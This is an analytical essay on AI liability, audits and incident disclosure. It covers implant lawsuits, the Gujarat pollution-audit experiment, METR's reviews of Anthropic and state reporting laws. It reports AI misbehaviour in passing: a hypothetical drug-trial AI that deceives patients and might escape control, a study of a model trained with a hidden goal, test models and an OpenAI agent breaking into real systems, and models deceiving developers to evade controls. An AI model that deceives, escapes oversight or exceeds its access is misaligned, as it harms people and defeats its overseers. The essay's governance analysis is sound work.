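Courts can cause mistakes of prohibition too. In the 1980s Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. Surgeons began to find that the implants were breaking up, and in June 1990 Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each device. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending 651 suits took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while the company had earned only a few thousand dollars from the jaw implants. It stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, including heart valves, and other large suppliers pulled out as well.

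In an earlier study, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new inventions. They sorted American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow categories and compared those made up mostly of implants with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants, the two kinds at the centre of the lawsuits, to separate the supply problem from worries about the faulty devices themselves.

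Before 1990, implant categories averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than other categories. Afterwards the other categories averaged 2.06, so implant categories would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. They averaged about 0.56 less than that, or 36 percent. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. They had done so before 1990, which supports the assumption. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so a general loss of faith in implants is a less likely explanation.

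In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Correcting this mistake took more than a decade, even though the industry had explained the problem to a Senate subcommittee in 1994. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract any harm those devices might have done. They also note that the few earlier studies found that more liability usually goes with more innovation. The implant case was unusual because a large supplier faced enormous risks for tiny sales.

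AI may often look like that. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model might earn a few thousand dollars from a start-up that offers medical advice. If the start-up went bankrupt, its injured customers would sue the developer, which could respond by banning medical uses. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen.

### Harms that lawsuits handle badly

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from Ramakrishnan's figures.

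| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Expected loss to the company if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the company would choose the basic one, because the company's total expected cost would be $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one.

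Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful company can hope to escape liability altogether. His numbers only partly support this. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company will adopt it, since paying $50 million is cheaper than paying $60 million. If courts insist on the comprehensive programme, the company is better off staying with the basic one and risking bankruptcy. He concedes that insolvency remains a severe problem under either rule. A company that expects to lose a ruinous case may even take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

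He is more worried that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their own models. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that the company knew. Losing these investigations would be especially harmful because AI developers understand their models far better than anyone else does. Legislatures could counter this by imposing extra damages on companies that fail to look for harms or disclose them, but he concludes that AI also needs regulation before harm occurs.

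Some harms are hard to trace. If criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never learn which model they used. If it does, the developer can reply that a dozen other models would have worked too. Other harms are too small for any one victim to sue over. A shopping assistant that steers ten million people into overpaying by $20 each costs them $200 million in total, but no lawyer will take a $20 case. Class actions can combine such claims, but many companies' terms of service require customers to arbitrate their claims privately and individually.

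Negligence law also generally does not compensate people for purely financial or emotional harm, so if an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer might have no claim against a careless developer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap by borrowing from the rules on fraud and other deliberate wrongs.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophes before they happen. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate for. He would therefore add punitive damages to smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes his wider plan, which includes strict liability and compulsory insurance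 that increases with a model's dangerous abilities.

In one example, a company uses an AI system to run a drug trial. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives them, and some become ill. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains why ordinary damages would be too low. This system's faults showed early, but a more capable one might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control.

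Suppose a fault in a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $1 million accident. Ordinary damages for the accident would cost the developer only $100,000 on average. If a court added $10 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer would expect to pay a further $1 billion, which matches the expected harm from the catastrophe. This gives the developer a reason to fix the fault before anything happens.

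The scheme works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. If the small accident also had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the punitive damages would have to be $1 trillion, which nobody could collect. In an online discussion, Weil accepts that the scheme would not work very well if developers expected few small accidents to serve as warnings.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. In the drug trial, the company could train its system never to lie to patients without making it any less likely to seek control. Weil agrees that this is a risk and says, in a reply to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that damages should depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. A court would then have to estimate that effect as well as the chance of a disaster that has never happened,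 and a jury would get little help from experts who disagree by a factor of a hundred.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, but the example above requires ten thousand times. Weil's best precedent is probably a 1993 case in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage.

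Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's case for strict liability. Weil argues that negligence cannot reach harms that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model that could cause such harms may itself be careless, just as courts can hold a drug company negligent for selling a medicine too dangerous for anyone to take. Developers defending harmful models have all said that they took reasonable care, and he found none that claimed nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behaviour.

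### AI cases and laws in late 2026

The best-known cases concern chatbots and vulnerable users, and companies have changed their products much faster than courts have reached verdicts.

| Case or law | From harm to change in a product |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, over a 14-year-old who died in February 2024 | New suicide warnings after 8 months; an end to open-ended chats for under-18s after 21 months |
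| OpenAI, over Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 | Parental controls after 5 months |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | Safety duties took effect 22 months after the Character.AI death |
| EU product liability directive | None yet; it covers products sold after December 9, 2026 |
| Suits against OpenAI in October 2026 | None yet attributable to the suits |
| Suit to halt frontier development, November 2026 | None; no ruling by mid-November |

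Character.AI announced its first changes on the day the boy's mother sued, and OpenAI promised parental controls within days of the Raine suit. Software is easy to alter, and the companies probably learned faster from the publicity than from any judge. Regulators and legislators were pressing them at the same time, so the suits were not the only reason for the changes. No one outside the companies knows how well the changes work.

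The law has moved more slowly. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the Character.AI case and allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle that case and four others on undisclosed terms. Other developers therefore did not learn how much the settlements cost or what a jury would have considered careless, and no appeals court had a chance to review the judge's reasoning.

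New cases keep arriving. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the claims echo ones that Meta had recently settled. The states filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and large identical passages, so eight judges will consider much the same argument, though they may reach different conclusions. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that the chatbot designed a schedule for coming off anti-seizure medication for a woman who died earlier in the year. Her parents sued within months of her death, whereas Borel had worked with asbestos for more than thirty years before he sued.

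Legislators have mostly responded to the same injuries. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Another California law, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A Florida bill proposed damages of up to $10,000 per violation, and a Michigan bill proposed punitive damages for harm to minors. The federal AI LEAD Act of 2025, which has not passed, would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules.

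The EU has gone further with a revised directive, replacing one from 1985, that makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Where technical complexity makes a defect or its cause excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume either once the victim has shown that it is likely, which should help with hard-to-trace harms. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which leaves out some of the models that are hardest to recall. The Commission proposed the revision in September 2022, and more than four years will have passed before it applies to any product.

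The suit of November 12, 2026 asks a court to act before a catastrophe. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Public Citizen and three other nonprofits want a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits cite cyberattacks involving AI and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and alleges that several practices are unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

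That law provides for court orders and the return of money, but not damages, so the suit avoids the problem of companies too poor to pay for a catastrophe. It also loses much of what makes liability a good way to learn, because one judge would decide for five of the leading developers at once, with no past catastrophe to examine and no rival approach to compare. A judge can lift such an order when circumstances change, but the companies would need to know what evidence would be enough, and they could not gather it by building the models the order forbids.

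## Do audits find errors or only certify that none were found?

A lawsuit usually opens a company's records only after someone has been harmed. An audit can open them earlier, but that helps only if the auditors know where to look and lose nothing by reporting what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors mostly stopped filing false reports once factories no longer chose and paid them. American credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, and financial regulators wrote their ratings into law.

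### What an AI auditor examines

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, its plan for managing serious risks. In a more demanding audit, the auditor judges whether the plan is any good. An auditor may also test the model directly.

Suppose a developer promises to ask each new model 200 questions about biology, and to add safeguards if the model gets more than half of them right. An auditor checking compliance confirms that staff asked the questions and counted the answers correctly, so a developer with a useless set of questions could pass every year. An auditor judging the plan asks whether a model that scores 45 percent could still help someone make a weapon. An auditor testing the model might watch novices try to use it in a laboratory.

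In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says that many of the claims AI companies make are too vague to verify. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. She says that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. She therefore wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses and gather evidence, as scientists do, before anyone talks about verifying a company's case.

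An audit's value also depends on who picks and pays the auditor, what the company lets the auditor see, and who decides what to publish. The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from factories.

### An experiment on pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the state could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper one cost up to about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

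Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly put about half under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
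- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

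Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit on particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
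| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. So the result can't be due to better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so a plant slightly over the limit had less reason to clean up. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard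 deviations.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say for certain which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also think each change depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, for instance, auditors known for leniency would keep attracting business despite the back-checks.

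The experiment also relied on a regulator that acted on bad news. In the year before it began, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. An honest report on an AI model will change much less if nobody has the power or the will to respond to it.

Another difficulty is that no instrument measures whether a model poses a low risk of catastrophe, whereas a second engineer can check the first by measuring the same chimney. An AI regulator could instead test auditors by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether they find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes such a test. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate. Three teams worked it out. The fourth failed, but it could only use the model as a customer would, without access to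 its parameters or training data. One exercise with four teams proves little about auditors in general, but regulators could repeat it cheaply and record how often auditors find the fault.

### How credit ratings became part of the law

A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed brokers to hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC did not define the term, but its staff accepted the three main agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other regulators used the same category in their rules for money market funds, insurers and pension funds. The SEC recognized only a few more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the number to three again by the end of 2000.

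In the same decade the agencies stopped relying on investors' subscriptions and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. An issuer could now pay whichever agency it preferred. It also had to buy a rating, because many regulated investors could not hold its bonds without one, so the agencies would have had customers even if investors had learned nothing from the ratings.

The worst results came from bonds backed by home loans. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis reported that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83 percent of those it had given that rating in 2006. Payment by issuers was one cause, and another was that the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. On the effect of payment, Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared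 an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed most where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have the most business at stake.

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find substitutes. Bank regulators had changed their main capital rules by 2013. The SEC took until 2015 to finish removing ratings from its rules on money market funds, and until 2023 to remove them from a rule on trading during securities offerings.

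One attempt at correction failed within days. The act exposed rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings that appeared in official offering documents, so in July 2010 the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. An SEC rule required ratings in the documents for some asset-backed bonds, so sales of those bonds stalled. The SEC's staff suspended the requirement that week and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Outside the federal rulebooks, state insurance regulators still rely on ratings, and the Federal Reserve used them to decide which companies qualified when it began buying corporate bonds in 2020.

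Congress had also asked the SEC to study a system in which a board would assign rating agencies to new bonds, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The SEC reported in 2012 but did not adopt the system, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

An AI law could create the same dependence if it let companies release any model that a named evaluator graded as low risk. Insurers and government buyers might adopt the grade for convenience, and legislators who lost faith in the evaluator would then have to replace it everywhere at once. They could reduce that danger by requiring an audit without giving companies any legal privilege for a good result.

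### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside reviews of an AI company so far are probably METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic was expected to revise its report, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

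Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals that the company has failed to notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

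The reasons are more useful than the verdict. If the risk is low because the models can't do much, the finding will go out of date as the models improve. Readers given only a grade of "low risk" would not have known that.

The doubt about detection matters even more. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the audit would catch nine in ten dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 1 percent. If it would catch one in ten, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 9 percent.

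Preparing for an outside reviewer can expose errors too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

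### The terms for assessors inside the companies

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and they say its feedback did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since offered better terms. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

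| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Can the company block a report? | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |

Anthropic gives one team, METR, deeper access, while OpenAI brings in more organisations with different methods. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and weaker rights to publish. METR works at both companies, which should help it compare them, although a blind spot in its methods could affect its evaluations of both. It had already tried a comparison in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

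Anthropic soon used its power to redact on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its conclusions about risk appeared in full. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

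Readers have to take much of that on trust. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If a report contains only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the investigation was thorough or lenient. Competitors also learn from each other mostly through public documents, because private exchanges of safety information are legally and socially awkward. They can't test a safety method they can't read about, though Anthropic's worry about competitors is reasonable.

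METR does not take money for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes the conflict of interest that did most to corrupt the audits in Gujarat. The company still picks the evaluator, however, and can end the arrangement. Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, whom the banks can't dismiss. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

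METR's critical reviews are some evidence that it does not simply please its host. A harder test of its independence will come when a bad report would delay an important product.

Anthropic is also bringing in the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI. If much of Anthropic's investment goes to Accenture, the partnership will be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic concedes in the announcement that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should see and report.

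### Will the Illinois audits be independent?

Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028, so a company will no longer be able to end outside review by withdrawing an invitation. But the developer hires the auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The conflict of interest could be worse for AI auditors because they have so few potential clients. An audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 plants, and a team with 15 would lose less than 7 percent of its work if one left. An AI auditor with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income. Auditors also have a reason to be strict, since a firm that missed a notorious failure might lose all four clients. But credit rating agencies had reputations to protect too, and they still gave high ratings to risky securities.

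Illinois has until 2028 to change how auditors are paid. Developers could pay a fee to the state, which would assign auditors from an approved list and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. The obstacle is a shortage of experts. METR's whole team inside Anthropic has six members, and randomly assigning unqualified firms would produce honest reports of little value. The state might have to let developers choose their auditors at first and begin with the repeat checks, which need fewer experts.

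If an audit checks only whether a developer complies with its own framework, the developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less.

### Should private verifiers compete?

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a market for this kind of work. Under their proposal, a government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must sign up with one of these regulators but may choose which. In Dean Ball's voluntary version, a developer that joins a private body and follows its standards gets protection from some lawsuits. SB 813, a California bill, took a similar approach. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against some claims for injury or damage.

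Having several bodies is attractive because they could try different methods at once. One might rely on attacks by expert hackers, another on inspecting a model's internal workings, and a third on close monitoring after release. Each could revise its tests in weeks, without waiting for a legislature, and others could copy whatever worked.

But developers may pick the most lenient private body, as bond issuers could. Under Ball's proposal, if a body ignores its members' failings, the government revokes its licence and all its members lose their legal protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid careless bodies. Hadfield and Clark would have the government monitor results and revoke the licences of regulators that miss their targets.

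Both answers depend on someone noticing that a verifier is lax. Frequent small accidents would soon reveal this for self-driving cars, but it would take much longer to notice when the failures are rare disasters. Suppose a strict verifier passes only models with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, while a lax one accepts 1 in 100. If each certifies ten models for five years, the strict verifier has a 95 percent chance of seeing no serious accidents, and the lax one still has a 61 percent chance. The lax one is also cheaper and quicker, so by then it may have won most of the customers.

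Protecting certified companies from lawsuits adds a further risk, because a company would then have reason to buy a certificate even if it revealed nothing, as was true of ratings. The protection would also weaken liability, which is one of the few other ways to discover that a verifier has been careless.

A government could license several verifiers with different methods and assign each developer to one at random, so that developers couldn't choose their own. It could pay the verifiers from a common fund and reward those whose findings are confirmed by a second review. Verifiers would then have less incentive to be fast and cheap, and developers would complain about slow ones, sometimes with good reason. With only a handful of frontier developers, it could also take many years to learn from real models which method works best. The government could find out sooner by testing verifiers on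 planted faults, because they could all examine the same flawed model in the same month.

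## Does disclosure give society feedback it can use?

Disclosure laws make AI companies tell outsiders about risks before anyone sues. Whether this helps depends on who receives the information, how soon, and whether the company has a reason to be honest. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI told the agency that ran the site 83 days later.

### Who receives the information?

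Some of the disclosures these laws require are public. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new model. Anyone can read these documents, so a rival can copy a good method and a campaigner can compare a promise with what the company did. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made such a comparison in September 2026. It said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its new models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group can't force OpenAI to publish anything, but the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

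Other reports go to an authority in confidence. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Confidentiality lets a company include details that would help a competitor or a hacker if published. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to see the summaries, and it can't order a company to change a model.

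Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong. In California they go to a state office, which can pass them to the governor, legislators, other state agencies or the federal government. The public cannot get them through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even legislators and the governor may see redacted versions.

Employees can reveal that any of these documents is false or missing. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to manage the gravest risks if they tell a manager, the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Contractors, and employees in other jobs, would have to rely on older laws. The act also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Successful whistleblowers can recover their lawyers' fees, according to National Law Review. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing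 staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Its current *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation and has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns.

Whistleblowers matter because the fines are small. Suppose that reporting an embarrassing incident would cost a company $20 million in lost business, while hiding it would cost nothing unless the truth came out, in which case the company would lose $60 million and pay a $1 million fine. On average, the company saves money by hiding the incident whenever the chance of exposure is below about 33 percent. Doubling the fine would lower that figure only to 32 percent. A few employees who feel safe talking to the attorney general could do far more to change the company's decision, because they would make exposure more likely.

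### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

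The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots have an incentive to report. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will normally waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days, though it can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

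NASA's analysts read each report and may telephone the pilot for details. They then remove the names and return the identifying slip to the pilot. If they find a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. Suppose five crews report that they almost confused two navigation points with similar names. Each crew might have blamed its own carelessness, but an analyst who sees all five reports can tell the FAA, which can rename one of the points and issue new charts. NASA can't order the change, so the system depends on the FAA's willingness to act.

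Pilots, controllers and others now send in about 100,000 reports a year. The reports show how mistakes happen but not how often, because people choose whether to report. A sudden rise in reports may reflect more danger or just more publicity. Nobody can say how much of the long fall in airline deaths is due to the system, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

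An AI version of the incident reporting system for pilots would be harder to keep confidential, because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. If an agency described an agent that broke into a site hosting AI models, people in the industry would know whose agent it was. SB 53 also doesn't waive penalties for companies that report, so a company's main legal reason to report an incident is the fear that someone else will report it.

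### What happened when factories published their emissions

In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to report how much they released of about 300 toxic chemicals. The resulting Toxics Release Inventory let anyone look up a factory by name and see its reported releases, but it didn't limit them.

Some companies acted before the first figures came out. In 1988 the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent within about four years. The economist James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when EPA released the national figures. By EPA's count, releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1999.

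Researchers dispute how much of that fall was real. Factories could estimate their releases and change their estimation methods from year to year. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi later found that large reported reductions did not always match readings from EPA's air monitors. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful.

The reporting limits distorted the figures too. A factory that uses less than 10,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year generally doesn't have to report it. Suppose a factory uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000, then uses 9,900 the next year and releases 1,960. Its reported releases fall to zero, although its actual releases fell by only 40 pounds. Lori Bennear estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. New pollution laws also caused some of the national decline, and no earlier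 figures show the trend before factories had to report.

The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by less than its totals suggest. A pound of benzene is the same in Ohio as in Texas, so the inventory had a common unit, which AI disclosure lacks. But pounds were only a rough guide to danger, since some chemicals on the list are far more toxic than others.

AI companies have no common unit for counting incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. These figures mostly reflect what each company chose to write about, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehaved seven times as often. METR adds that many of the public accounts contain very little information, which makes it harder to judge how serious the cases were.

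*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends a set of facts that every incident report should include and a larger set that developers should keep for investigators, such as logs of what the agent did. Shared requirements would make individual incidents easier to compare. To compare companies, regulators would also need to know how many runs each company had searched for incidents and how carefully.

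### What must AI companies report, and how fast?

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
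- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

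The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines.

| Rules | What companies must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
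| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four kinds | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The Commission's AI Office | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | 5 days |
| | Deaths | The same | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The same | 15 days |

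California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code also calls for updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, followed by a final report. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena say that the American state laws require reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary.

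New York's shorter deadline will not help much if few incidents meet the definition. Three of the four kinds of incident count only after someone has suffered harm, and the public would usually hear about deaths or a billion dollars of damage anyway. The other kind can count before anyone suffers harm, but the company must first decide whether its model was really deceptive and whether the incident reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need reports to find this out.

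Arnold and Llerena would have companies report any surprising behaviour, safety failure or sign of advanced ability in a dangerous field, and save the narrow definition for more demanding reports. This would probably produce a lot of reports. If a company runs a billion agent tasks a year and one in a million surprises it, that company alone would send the state 1,000 reports a year. To keep the number manageable, they suggest regular summaries for all but the most urgent cases. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the definition and ask follow-up questions, since nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

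### The first year of SB 53

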